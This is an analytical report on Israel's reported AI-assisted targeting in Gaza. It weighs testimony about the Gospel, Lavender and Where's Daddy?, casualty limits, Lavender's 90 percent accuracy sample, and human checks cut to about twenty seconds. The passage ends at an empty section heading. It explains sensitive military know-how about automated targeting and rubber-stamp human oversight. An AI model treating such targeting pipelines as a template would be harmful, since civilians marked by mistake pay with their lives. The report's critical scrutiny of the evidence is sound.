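# Reported civilian casualty limits in Israel's AI-assisted targeting in Gaza

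## The reports, their sources and the ideas needed to follow them

Israeli intelligence officers have told journalists that their army used two data systems, the Gospel and Lavender, to propose buildings and people in Gaza as bombing targets after October 2023. These officers, nearly all of them anonymous, say that people checked many of the proposals only briefly before a strike. They also say that commanders set limits in advance on how many civilians a strike on a given kind of target could kill, and changed those limits as the war went on. The Israeli military denies that the tools select targets, and says that officers assess each target and the expected civilian harm individually.

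The war began on 7 October 2023, when gunmen led by Hamas attacked southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people by Israel's count and took some 250 hostages into Gaza. Hamas, a Palestinian Islamist movement, governed Gaza at the time. It ran ministries and a police force as well as a military wing, the al-Qassam Brigades, so a person could work for Hamas without fighting for it. Much of the dispute over targeting concerns that difference. A smaller armed group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad, also fought from Gaza.

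About 2.3 million people lived in Gaza, on roughly 365 square kilometres, or more than 6,000 per square kilometre. Militants lived among them, in family houses and apartment blocks, and Hamas had dug tunnels under whole neighbourhoods. The officers who criticise the army largely agree with it that Hamas puts civilians in danger by operating among them.

Israel's air campaign was far heavier than those in its earlier wars in Gaza. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* lists the number of targets struck in each war. The 2023 figure comes from the army's spokesperson. The daily rates are these numbers divided by the number of days they cover.

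| Operation | Days | Targets struck | Per day (about) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cast Lead, 2008 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| Pillar of Defense, 2012 | 8 | 1,500 | 190 |
| Protective Edge, 2014 | 51 | 5,266 to 6,231 | 100 to 120 |
| Guardian of the Walls, 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 135 |
| The present war, to 10 November 2023 | 35 | 15,000 | 430 |

Intelligence sources told the magazine that the air force had run out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and after ten days in 2021. In 2023 it did not run out, and the journalists wanted to know why. The harm to civilians in those weeks of 2023 is easier to document than the reason. *Patterns of harm analysis*, by Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm from air strikes, covers 606 incidents between 7 and 31 October 2023 in which at least 5,139 civilians reportedly died. These are only a fraction of the incidents that the group's researchers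 have monitored.

### Targets, files and limits

In the law of war, a target is a person or object that a force may attack, such as a fighter, a rocket launcher or a building in military use. The reports use the word more loosely, for anyone or anything the army has marked for possible attack, whether or not a court would accept the marking. The army keeps a record, called a target file, on each possible target. Five of the magazine's sources said the file for a private home includes a casualty estimate, which is the number of civilians a strike would probably kill.

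Collateral damage is the harm that an attack does to civilians and their property when the attacker is aiming at something else. The Hebrew term is *nezek agavi*, which Israeli soldiers shorten to "naza". According to the officers, the army also used a casualty limit, the largest number of civilians whom officers could kill in one strike on a given class of target without special permission. They say the army calls this limit the "collateral damage degree".

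Each house has its own estimate, while a single limit applies to a whole class of targets. Suppose the estimate for a house is eight and the limit for its class is five. Officers may not carry out the strike on their own authority. If a commander raises the limit to ten, they may, although nothing about the house or the people in it has changed.

Proportionality, the legal rule at stake, sets no numerical limit on civilian casualties. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive in relation to the concrete military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test therefore applies to what the commander expected before the attack, and the number of people killed is at most evidence of that expectation. A separate rule, distinction, requires the attacker to tell fighters from civilians and to presume that a person is a civilian.

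The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings and other physical objects as targets, while Lavender concerns people. Officers describe Lavender as a system that scores almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. They say anyone who scores above a cut-off, which officers choose, becomes a possible target. The military acknowledges only a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. A third tool, which officers call Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts them when a listed person enters the family home.

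None of these tools carries out attacks. Taylor Kate Woodcock, a researcher in international law, said in an interview she gave with the computer scientist Rainer Rehak, *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), that Lavender is used at an early stage and its results pass through other systems before an aircraft or a gun crew attacks. Proposing a target means suggesting a person or building to attack, while approving a strike means deciding that the army will attack it. In every account, a human approves the strike.

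Accounts differ on how much human review follows the tools' recommendations. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), an article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, reports the view of two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, that the tools do only "very preliminary" work and that legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers then analyse the recommendations in a "target room". Two of the officers who spoke to journalists had served in target operation rooms, and they describe a much less thorough review.

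### The evidence, report by report

*'A mass assassination factory'* (Abraham, 2023), published on 30 November 2023, was the first detailed account of the Gospel's use in this war. Yuval Abraham, an Israeli journalist, wrote it for +972 Magazine, a non-profit outlet run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. He spoke to seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence, including air force personnel, and also drew on Palestinian testimony and the army's own statements.

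The seven sources did not all have equally good knowledge of the system. One had worked in the Targets Administrative Division, a unit that the army created in 2019 to produce targets faster with artificial intelligence. Others knew the system from earlier wars. The security official who described the marking of junior operatives' homes (a junior operative is a low-ranking member, or alleged member, of an armed group's military wing) had attacked targets in previous operations, and he introduced his account of the present one with the words "to my understanding". He knew the subject but was inferring current practice from past practice, so his evidence should count for less than that of someone who took part in the present operation.

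On 2 November 2023, four weeks before Abraham's article, the army's spokesperson announced that it was using the Gospel and praised the system for producing targets quickly. But nobody outside the army can trace particular strikes to the system, or knows how many of the 15,000 targets it proposed or how many of its proposals officers rejected. Abraham acknowledges that he and his colleagues have no figures for the militants killed in strikes on homes, and without those it is hard to judge how often the intelligence was right.

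In December 2023 the Guardian published its own article on the Gospel, but it quoted some of the same testimony, so it is not fully independent confirmation. The American public broadcaster OPB published *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) in the middle of that month, by which time Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets. The article reports the military's claim that the Gospel finds enemy fighters and equipment rapidly while reducing civilian casualties, and critics' reply that the system is unproven at best.

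Lavender became public on 3 April 2024, when +972 Magazine and Local Call published a second investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024). Its sources were six intelligence officers who had served during the war and had been directly involved in using artificial intelligence to generate human targets, which makes them better witnesses to current practice than the seven who spoke the previous November. Abraham identifies several of them by a letter. A. and B. had served in target operation rooms, and B., a senior officer, had used Lavender himself. C. had worked with several of the automated programs. One source had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender.

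Attributing most of the individual claims in Abraham's Lavender report to "six officers" is misleading, because fewer than six made them. Four say that the system marked some 37,000 people, three say that the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, and two give the early limit on civilian casualties in strikes on them (one says 15, the other 20). The best-known detail, a twenty-second check, comes only from B., who was describing his own habit.

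The dates in the accounts are also hard to reconcile. The sources say that the army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. E., another of the officers, says that the mass bombing of junior operatives took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. A further source places the widest use of the lists some weeks later, after ground troops had entered Gaza. Officers working in different places may have seen different things, and the discrepancies don't suggest that anyone made up their account. But they make the number of strikes that followed from Lavender's proposals very uncertain.

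Two pieces of evidence in the Lavender investigation do not depend on anyone's memory of the war. One is a 2021 book, published under a pen name, in which the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, argued for a machine that would generate thousands of targets. The other is a 2023 lecture in which the head of the unit's data science centre described a tool that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) examined the lecture and concluded that the tool was either Lavender or another one built on the same technology. The method therefore existed before the war. The lecturer insisted that humans make the final decisions, but the lecture does not show whether officers worked that way in October 2023.

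The Guardian's own article on Lavender, published that April, drew on the same officers' accounts as +972's report, so it is not independent corroboration. Fortune (2024) noted that +972 had shared the accounts with the newspaper, and The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* likewise describes the Guardian's report as based on the same sources. Two newsrooms did judge the witnesses credible enough to print, which lends their accounts some support.

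Human Rights Watch has since confirmed that the military uses a tool that does what officers say Where's Daddy? does, but it could not confirm further technical details. Nor could it document when and where the army had used any of the tools, or how far officers had combined them with other intelligence. The last of these gaps matters most, because a weak tool does less damage if officers check its output against better intelligence. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis by the British defence think-tank RUSI, concludes that nobody outside the army can fully judge the claims without full access to its systems.

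The New York Times published the broadest inquiry on 26 December 2024. *Israel loosened rules at start of Gaza war*, a summary by the Australian news agency AAP, reports that the inquiry drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, over 25 of whom had helped to choose or vet targets. The Israeli news site Ynet adds that the newspaper reviewed dozens of military documents. The inquiry's main finding, about rules rather than software, was that immediately after the attack of 7 October the army gave mid-ranking officers authority to order strikes that put up to 20 civilians at risk.

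That is the higher of the two figures in the Lavender investigation, but here it comes from many more people, and the reporting also draws on documents. According to The Forward's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7*, the army told the newspaper that it had changed its rules of engagement but maintained that its methods were lawful. The army and the newspaper therefore agree that the rules were loosened. The army has not published the rules, so their wording and the dates of each change still rest on the newspaper's reading of its sources.

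The latest addition is a film, "Naza", by Abraham and Rachel Szor, which premiered at the Venice Film Festival on 10 September 2026 and won the Special Jury Prize. The New Indian Express' *Oscar-winning Israeli filmmakers' documentary on Gaza war premieres at Venice Film Festival* describes 24 military insiders, including intelligence officers and soldiers, whom the directors filmed in secret on Tel Aviv rooftops over three years. Szor said some of them had designed or operated the systems, and they sketch on camera how the systems worked. The Palestinian death toll had passed 73,000 by the time of the premiere, according to the newspaper.

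The film's 24 sources cannot simply be added to the six officers behind the Lavender investigation, because some of them may well be officers whom Abraham had already quoted. Viewers cannot tell, since the directors altered every face and voice. The film builds on reporting that +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian published between 2023 and 2025, and the directors say in Outlook India's *NAZA Trailer* (2026) that many of its revelations appeared in print almost as soon as they learned of them.

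The witnesses had reason to remain anonymous. Eyal Zamir, the military's chief of staff, called the film a "blood libel", and The Free Press Journal's *NAZA Documentary Backlash* (2026) reports that the military is considering legal action over the film and its sources. Their anonymity protects them but also prevents others from questioning them. Abraham is behind both magazine investigations and the film, so the New York Times is the only one of these outlets whose evidence clearly comes from a separate inquiry.

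### The reported order of steps

When the process starts with the Gospel, the proposal is a building, and an officer looks it over before a strike. For people, Abraham arranges his Lavender investigation in six stages. With the human check, which he treats as part of the first stage, on a line of its own, the order for a junior operative runs as follows:

1. Lavender scores the residents of Gaza, and those above the rating cut-off become possible targets.
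2. An officer checks the proposal, in many cases briefly.
3. Tracking software such as Where's Daddy? links the person to a family home and alerts an officer when he enters it.
4. Officers choose the weapon.
5. Officers apply the casualty limit that commanders have set for that class of target.
6. Software produces the casualty estimate for the house, which has to fall within the limit.
7. The air force bombs the house, on several occasions without anyone having verified that the person was still inside.

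## How the systems proposed targets, and the score that marked a person as a militant

### The Gospel

Outsiders know much less about the Gospel than about Lavender. Rehak, in the interview *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, describes it in general terms as a system that classifies Gaza's buildings by use, from private homes and businesses to military sites. Human Rights Watch says it uses surveillance data, and found articles from 2020 and 2023 on the army's website about a tool of this kind. The 2023 article names the Gospel. An intelligence source told +972 Magazine that the system handles more data than tens of thousands of officers could and recommends sites for bombing in real time. None of these sources can explain why it marks one building and not another.

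The recommendations reportedly include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Most of these homes belong to fairly junior men, the magazine's sources say, because senior figures go into the tunnels as soon as fighting starts. The sources divide the targets that Israeli aircraft struck into four classes: tactical targets such as rocket launchers and weapons stores, tunnels, the homes of operatives, and "power targets", which are high-rises and public buildings such as banks and universities. Three officers who worked on strikes against power targets in the past said that the army hits these buildings so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas. According to figures from the army's spokesperson on 11 October 2023, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets that the air force bombed in the first five days of the war were power targets.

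The best-known figures for target production come from Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief of staff. In a 2023 interview with Ynet, quoted by +972 Magazine, he said that the army had at times created 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war the new "machine" generated 100 every day. Taken literally, that is a 730-fold increase in the daily rate.

Kochavi's figure of 100 targets a day was for the Targets Administrative Division, which has hundreds of officers and soldiers as well as software, so it is what a large staff produced with the help of AI. His figure of 50 a year for earlier times cannot have been the army's whole output, because Israel struck about 1,500 targets in eight days in 2012, and collecting that many at 50 a year would have taken thirty years. He may have had quiet years in mind, or only the kind of target that takes long intelligence work. The two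 figures also come from different conditions, since an army at war has far more targets to find when its enemy is moving about and firing.

The figure of 100 new targets a day is also hard to reconcile with the 2021 war, when Israel struck about 135 targets a day and, according to the intelligence sources, had run out of worthwhile ones after ten days. If the division was still adding 100 a day at that point, officers must have considered many of them not worth striking. One source who worked in the division said that its staff worked quickly from a checklist and that their superiors judged them by the number of targets they generated. People judged this way will produce many targets, including some poor ones.

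Kochavi's rate of 100 new targets a day also cannot explain the jump to about 430 targets struck per day in 2023. Over 35 days it gives 3,500 targets, less than a quarter of the 15,000 that the army says it struck. The rest must have come from a faster system, other kinds of intelligence or a stock that the army had built up before the war. There is some evidence for a stock. Earlier in 2023 the officer in charge of the army's target bank told the Jerusalem Post that the army could, for the first time, generate targets faster than it attacked them. Power targets such as tower blocks are also easy to list years in advance because they do not move. The Gospel may therefore have contributed most to the October 2023 bombing before that month began, though only the army's records could confirm this.

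The rule for what counts as a target also matters more than speed. A former intelligence official told the magazine that every building in Gaza has something of Hamas in it, so anyone who wants to turn a high-rise into a target will be able to. A source who took part in earlier wars said he and his colleagues had to look for high-rises where they could attribute half a floor to Hamas. If half a floor is enough, better software will mainly produce a longer list of targets. Lavender raises the same problem with people, and officers have described how it works in more detail.

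### From known militants to a score

Before this war, the army used the term "human target" for a senior military operative whom it could kill at home even with civilians around. According to the officers in the Lavender investigation, classifying a man this way took a long procedure they called "incrimination". An officer had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of the military wing, find his address and contact details, and establish when he was at home. Intelligence staff could do this by hand for a few dozen men.

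The officers told Abraham that after 7 October the army decided to treat every member of Hamas's military wing as a human target, whatever his rank. The list of targets grew from dozens to tens of thousands, and the army did not know who most of these men were. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. The system therefore had to find people the army had never investigated, which is much harder than tracking known operatives.

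The commander of Unit 8200, whom Human Rights Watch identifies as Yossi Sariel, had described such a system in his 2021 book, *The Human-Machine Team*. He argues that people cannot produce enough targets per day in a war, however many of them an army assigns to the work. He proposes a "target machine" that takes in pictures, phone data, contacts, social media connections and battlefield information on a whole population. The machine looks for features, which are recorded facts about a person that raise or lower suspicion of him. Sariel writes that there can be hundreds or thousands of features, such as belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and often changing address. People choose the features at first, and later the machine finds its own. He expects the machine to produce tens of thousands of targets and leaves the decision to attack to humans.

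Sariel never mentions Lavender, so his examples show what its designers may have had in mind but cannot establish which features they used. Human Rights Watch, which thinks the machine he describes closely resembles Lavender, also says that nobody can fully know what raises a score without access to the system.

In his February 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of the unit's data science centre, whom the army identifies only as Colonel Yoav, described a tool already in use. According to Israel Defense's *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders, says top IDF commander*, he said that it takes a list of people the army has incriminated and finds other dangerous people within seconds, work that used to take hundreds of investigators weeks. The unit used the tool in the 2021 war, updated it about 150 times during the fighting, and produced 200 new targets with its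 AI tools. The outlet lists the Gospel as a separate, earlier system.

Accounts of the lecture differ on whether the system searched only known militants or the wider population. Ynetnews quotes the colonel as saying that it picked out the leaders of rocket units "from a large pool of known militants". That is easier than finding militants among Gaza's 2.3 million people, almost all of whom are civilians. The slides, which Abraham obtained, support the idea that it searched the wider population, since they show a system that learns from existing operatives and then rates other Palestinians by how similar they are. But the success that the colonel reported in 2021 may have been on the easier problem, in which case it is weak evidence of how well such a tool would work on the whole of Gaza.

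The officers' account of Lavender matches the slides. Engineers gave the system information on known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. It found the features those men had in common, then searched for the same features in data that Israel's mass surveillance had collected on most of Gaza's residents. A person with several incriminating features got a high rating, which put them above the cut-off. The colonel had publicly described this adjustable cut-off more than a year before the anonymous officers did, saying, "We rank the results and determine the threshold."

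Features like Sariel's work badly in a war. On 13 October 2023 the army told 1.1 million people in northern Gaza to leave their homes, and within weeks some 1.7 million had moved. If Lavender used frequent changes of address as a feature, that feature would by then have fit most of the population. Phones are also unreliable evidence in war, when, according to one of Abraham's sources, Palestinians change them all the time, lose them, or give them to a friend or a wife. The army approved the wholesale use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the fighting, when the patterns that engineers had drawn from peacetime data were already out of date. It is not known how far the unit corrected for this, but it made 150 updates in eleven days in 2021, which suggests that it could change its tools quickly.

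### The learning method that outsiders infer

Nobody outside the army has examined Lavender's code. *Automating civilian harm*, a paper on the system by Woodcock and Rehak, was published in June 2026 at a computing conference on fairness and accountability. In *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“*, Rehak says that Lavender uses positive-unlabeled learning, a way of training a program when the only confirmed examples are of one kind. He states this as fact, but it is an inference. Human Rights Watch drew the same conclusion in September 2024 from the colonel's presentation, but cautioned that his tool might be related to Lavender rather than Lavender itself. These are not independent confirmations, because neither Rehak nor Human Rights Watch had access to the system and both relied on what Israeli officers have said or published. The inference is still a good one, since the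 method suits the problem that the officers describe.

An ordinary classifier learns from examples of both categories it must tell apart. A spam filter, for example, learns from messages that people have marked as spam or genuine. An army has a list of people it believes to be militants (the "positives") but no list of confirmed civilians. Everyone else is "unlabeled", a mixture of many civilians and some militants the army has not identified. The program learns to tell the people on the list from everyone else, and it treats an unlisted person who closely resembles them as a likely militant.

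The mathematics of the simplest textbook version is short. Take everyone who shares a certain set of features. Let *f* be the probability that such a person is a militant, and *g* the probability that he is on the army's list. Suppose that the list is a random draw from all militants and contains a fraction *c* of them. Then

*g* = *c* × *f*, and so *f* = *g* / *c*.

The program can estimate *g* from the data. To get *f*, which is what the army wants to know, someone has to supply *c*, and that requires knowing how many militants there are in all. Suppose, as an invented example, that *g* is 0.16 for a certain profile. If the army has listed 6,000 militants out of 30,000, *c* is 0.2 and a person with that profile has an 80 percent chance of being a militant. If there are only 20,000 militants, *c* is 0.3 and the chance drops to about 53 percent. The ranking of people stays the same because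 every *g* is divided by the same number, but the number of people above a given cut-off who are really militants changes.

A rating of 80 on Lavender's scale need not mean an 80 percent chance that the person is a militant. Officers call the rating a measure of likelihood, while Rehak describes it as a statistical similarity that the system converts into points from 1 to 100. If he is right, the rating only ranks people, and the army would have to find out separately what proportion of people at each rating are militants.

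The assumption that the list is a random draw is also doubtful here. If B. is right that Israel did not track junior operatives, then the people on the army's list were mainly those it had reason to watch, presumably the more senior and the more active. A program trained on their data learns the traits of men under surveillance. Some junior fighters will not share those traits, while some civilians will because they are related to these men or speak to them often. This is consistent with the mistakes officers described to Abraham. They said Lavender flagged police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, residents with the same name and nickname as an operative, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative.

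Human Rights Watch says the method relies to a large degree on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That is too strong as a criticism of the mathematics, which is sound when its assumptions hold. A better objection is that the training data contain no confirmed civilians, so they cannot be used to measure how many civilians the system has marked. Measuring that requires investigating a sample of the marked names by hand. The army did take such a sample, and much of the dispute over Lavender's accuracy is about how much can be concluded from it.

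Rehak (2026), in the talk announcement *AI as moral red herring in warfare*, writes that the actual goal of such systems is to produce civilian harm. The learning method does not support a claim about intent, because an army could use the same method with a high cut-off, properly investigate each name, and then say with some justification that it was protecting civilians.

### The cut-off and the 37,000 names

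Four officers said that Lavender marked 37,000 people as militants, most of them junior. That was 1.6 percent of Gaza's population. C. gave a similar figure when explaining why it did not matter if one strike fell through, saying that there were "another 36,000 waiting". The military denied to the magazine that such a list existed.

B. described the 37,000, often quoted as the number of militants the machine had discovered, as a peak. He said the number "changed all the time" because it depended on where officers set the threshold for counting someone as a Hamas operative. In his account, the list could grow in two ways, which he does not distinguish.

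Lowering the rating cut-off is the simpler way to lengthen the list, because the scores stay the same and more people pass. Everyone added has a lower score than everyone already listed, so if the scores are at all informative, the new names are less likely to be militants. Accuracy therefore falls as the list grows and is lowest among the newest names.

B. said that officers lowered the threshold when they were short of targets. On days when no one had a high enough rating to authorise a strike, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He described constant pressure from above, with people shouting at the officers to bring more targets. Colonel Yoav's lecture implies that someone decided how sure the army had to be, and that this determined the number of targets. On B.'s account, the army wanted a certain number of strikes and lowered the required certainty until it had enough targets. The lecture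 confirms that the threshold could be changed, but B. is the only officer quoted as saying that it was lowered because targets had run out.

The list also grows if the army widens its definition of a Hamas operative. B. said that when the definition was broader, the machine brought up "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". He thought it was a shame to waste bombs on them, since they helped the Hamas government but did not really endanger soldiers. Another source said that Lavender had also marked some minors, because age "was not a condition", although operatives were normally over 17.

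The training data can also affect who counts as a militant. The source who had worked with Lavender's data science team said the team trained the program on data about employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, and used the term "Hamas operative" loosely enough to include civil defence workers, who staff Gaza's rescue service. As he pointed out, this puts other people at risk as well as the rescue workers. The program treats the workers' communication patterns as a sign of militancy and gives higher scores to others who share them. Rescue workers call hospitals, officials and many strangers, and so do many residents who have nothing to do with Hamas. Raising the cut-off would not reliably remove these people, because the error is already in their scores.

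This claim about the training data comes from one person, and nobody outside the army can check it. But it is consistent with B.'s independent remark about what the machine brought up, and Human Rights Watch gives a reason to take it seriously. In the West Bank, the Israeli military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations as terrorist groups and detained people merely for belonging to them. Human Rights Watch says that if engineers trained Lavender with a definition that broad, the system's output would be skewed in the same way.

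### The 90 percent figure

The officers said that the army approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected. The staff found that it had correctly identified affiliation with Hamas in 90 percent of cases. Until then, Lavender had been only an auxiliary tool. Afterwards, officers said, they had to treat its classification of a man as a militant more or less as an order.

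The army was right to run a test of this kind, and many critics of the system give it too little credit for doing so. But the result is less reassuring than it sounds. If the ten percent error rate held for the whole list of 37,000, the army had marked 3,700 people for possible death by mistake. It did not attack everyone it marked, but B. said that the bombing "took out thousands". If the men it attacked were typical of the list, about a hundred of every thousand did not belong on it, not counting the families who died with them.

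Under the old procedure, a ten percent error rate would have meant a handful of mistakes among a few dozen senior men. One officer who relied on Lavender said that the army had no "zero-error" policy and treated mistakes statistically. An officer might not know whether the machine was right about a particular man, the source said, but would know that the list as a whole was good enough.

Sampling error adds some uncertainty. When a test finds 90 percent accuracy in a random sample of *n* people, the usual 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / *n*). "Several hundred" people could mean 300, which gives a margin of 3.4 percentage points, or 500, which gives 2.6. With 300, the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 86.6 to 93.4 percent, which on a list of 37,000 means between about 2,450 and 4,950 people wrongly marked. A bigger sample would narrow this range, but the figure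 has more serious problems than sampling error.

The larger problem is that a sample's result applies only to the list it was drawn from. This sample measured Lavender's accuracy at one cut-off, under one definition of Hamas, on data from mid-October 2023. If officers then lowered the cut-off, the 90 percent figure no longer applied. No source gives accuracy by score, so the following figures are invented to illustrate the effect. If the army tested a list of 20,000 names and found it 95 percent accurate, then added 17,000 names from lower down the ranking, of which 70 percent were right, the accuracy of the whole list would fall to about 84 percent.

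| Invented example | Names | Accuracy | Wrongly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the original cut-off | 20,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| Added by lowering the cut-off | 17,000 | 70% | 5,100 |
| Whole list | 37,000 | about 83.5% | 6,100 |

The officers could truthfully say that their test had shown 95 percent accuracy even if 6,100 people were on the list by mistake, five in six of them from the names that nobody had tested. If the first 20,000 names were 95 percent accurate, the added 17,000 would have to be about 84 percent accurate for the whole list to reach the reported 90 percent. That is possible if the scores fall off slowly below the old cut-off, but nobody has published evidence showing whether they do.

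In November 2023, +972 Magazine reported that Israel believed Hamas had about 30,000 members in Gaza. If 90 percent of the 37,000 people on Lavender's list were militants, the list included 33,300 militants, more than Hamas's entire estimated membership. Members of Islamic Jihad, whom Lavender was also used to identify, might make up the difference. But the system would then have had to find almost every member of both groups, including thousands of junior men whom Israel had never tracked, which is hard to believe. The estimate may have been too low. Otherwise, the list at its peak was less than 90 percent accurate, or the checkers counted people as Hamas whom the estimate left out.

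Abraham describes the sample in one place as a test of affiliation with Hamas. Elsewhere he concludes from its 90 percent accuracy figure that 10 percent of the people marked were not members of Hamas's military wing. These are different claims, since many of Hamas's employees were not fighters. If the staff who checked the sample counted police officers as correct results, the share of actual fighters was below 90 percent. How far below depends on the checkers' instructions, which nobody has reported.

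The sample probably also missed errors unrelated to affiliation. According to B., most of Lavender's mistakes arose when the target had given his phone to his son, an older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. He said this happened often. A checker who only confirms that the named person belongs to Hamas will not notice that someone else is now carrying his phone.

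B. nevertheless defended the statistical approach, saying he had more trust in it than in a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, he said, and the machine "did it coldly". People under that strain do make mistakes, and a system with a known error rate could well be better than an angry officer with an unknown one. Comparing the two would require the error rate of the army's analysts on the same task, which no source gives. The argument also depends on knowing the system's error rate. The officers describe a single sample, which the army took before it approved the lists, and none of them mentions a new one for the days when the cut-off was lower.

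## The human check on each proposed target

Only one accuracy sample was reported for the whole list, and the officer who reviewed each name before a strike was the last person who could catch a wrong one. Before the war, that officer had a lot of material to review. A Washington Post investigation, carried by the NZ Herald in December 2024, adds two requirements to the long "incrimination" procedure that officers described to Abraham. Three people familiar with the army's target bank, its store of approved targets, said analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date. Five people said a senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the bank.

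Checking a proposed name against a second source can catch many of the errors that the first misses. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 proposed names are wrong, and that any one source mistakenly confirms a wrong name one time in five (an invented figure). Checking against one source leaves 20 wrong names, and checking against two leaves four. The second check helps this much only if the sources go wrong for different reasons. Two reports that rely on the same phone number will both be wrong if someone else now has the phone.

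The army reduced these requirements in stages. Two people told the Post that it had required two pieces of "human-derived" intelligence to back up a Lavender prediction, and cut this to one at the outset of the war. The officers Abraham interviewed said that about two weeks into the war, after the accuracy sample, the army made Lavender's answer the default. From then on, they said, they did not have to find out why the machine had marked a man or look at the raw intelligence.

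The two accounts are consistent if the army cut the evidence it required from two pieces to one at the start and then, for junior operatives, to none. Neither newsroom sets out the whole sequence, but one of the Post's sources describes something close to it. The source thought it acceptable to halve the intelligence work in wartime, but said the problem was that "they sometimes cut all the work". In the invented example, those cuts would raise the number of wrong names from four to 20 and then back to 100.

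### Twenty seconds a name

B. said that he and his colleagues at first checked that the machine had not "got confused". They found that it was right most of the time, and eventually they checked only that the target was a man. The army assumed that Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list was probably a mistake. Officers apparently checked by listening, since B. said it doesn't take long to tell a male voice from a female one. He spent about 20 seconds on each name and checked dozens a day. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was a man, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to the casualty estimate.

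Later retellings have made B.'s 20 seconds sound like a general practice. For instance, +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* attributes it to "intelligence officers" in the plural. The male-or-female rule has better support. Abraham attributes it to several of his sources, and a person familiar with the work told the Post that at certain times the army required only corroboration that the target was male. An intelligence officer told the Post that poorly trained soldiers in the Gaza division had in some cases attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions at all.

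The Post also reports that vetting a target from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours, or nine to 900 times as long as B. spent. His habit therefore cannot have been the norm for every target, and was more likely the low end, for junior men, after the army had made Lavender's answer the default. The army's spokesperson told Abraham that an intelligence analyst must independently examine each target and verify that it is legitimate.

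### What the check could catch

Checking whether the target was male or female would catch a narrow kind of error, such as when an operative had handed his phone to his wife. It would miss most of the other mistakes that officers described, because those involve men.

| Mistake | Does checking for a man catch it? | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|
| A woman now has the operative's phone | Yes | |
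| His son, brother or another man has the phone | No | Matching the face or voice to the listed man |
| A man shares the operative's name and nickname | No | A second, independent source on who he is |
| The man is a police officer or rescue worker | No | Finding out what his job is |
| The man has left Hamas | No | Recent evidence of what he does |

Of the 100 wrong names in every 1,000, the check removes only the women. If 20 are women, 80 mistakes remain among 980 names, and the error rate falls from 10 percent to about 8. Even if half are women, it only falls to about 5 percent. No source gives the share of women among the wrong names, but it was probably well under half, because the engineers had trained the system on groups whose fighters are all men. The check cannot catch mistakes caused by phones that had passed to other men, and according to B., these were most of Lavender's mistakes.

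The Conversation sums up the practice as "male equals militant" and compares it with American drone strikes around 2010, when officials reportedly treated all men of military age as potential targets. The comparison is a little unfair to the Israeli procedure, because being a man did not put anyone on Lavender's list. But being a man was enough to keep a civilian on the list if Lavender had marked him by mistake.

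The army did have a better way to check identity. A soldier told the Post that it obtained photographs of people inside their homes, by a method he would not describe, and used facial recognition to compare them with pictures of Hamas members in the Lavender database. The matches appeared to be accurate. This check should reveal when a target's phone has passed to his brother, but it cannot show that the man in the picture is still active in Hamas. Some soldiers worried that the army had no other evidence that he was. It is unclear how often the army used the tool. If phone mix-ups were as common as B. says, officers where he worked cannot have relied on it routinely.

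Six officers told the New York Times, according to Ynet, that the army's databases of suspects' phone numbers and addresses were sometimes out of date, which raised the risk of mistaking civilians for militants. An officer who listens for a man's voice cannot tell from it how old the record is.

Senior commanders also could not easily make up for a weak check lower down, because to take more care with Lavender's names they would first have had to find out which ones they were. Analysts could click through to the information behind a prediction, but the Post's sources said that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human analysts. One former senior official doubted that even the person who prepared the report knew.

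### The check on buildings

Officers have said much less about the human check on the Gospel's proposals. The source from the Targets Administrative Division, whose staff worked from a checklist, told +972 Magazine there was no time to "delve deep into the target". A former intelligence officer said a person goes over each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it. Neither said what was on the checklist or how long the check took, and the former officer may not have served in this war.

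Whether a short check is enough depends on the kind of target. The Post describes an algorithm that searched thousands of satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide the digging for a buried rocket. A former officer said that such tools cut a week's work to 30 minutes. A short check may be enough here, because an analyst can see whether the fabric is in the photograph. But when the Gospel recommends a family home because an operative supposedly lives there, the house looks the same whether or not he is in Hamas, so the officer has to rely on the information about him in the file. The officer can use a checklist to confirm that the file names an operative without anyone having confirmed that the name is right.

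The pressure on the division's staff to generate large numbers of targets also affects the check on each one. Rejecting a proposal takes time and lowers the count, while a person who approves a bad one faces no consequences unless somebody later traces the mistake to them.

### The pressure for targets

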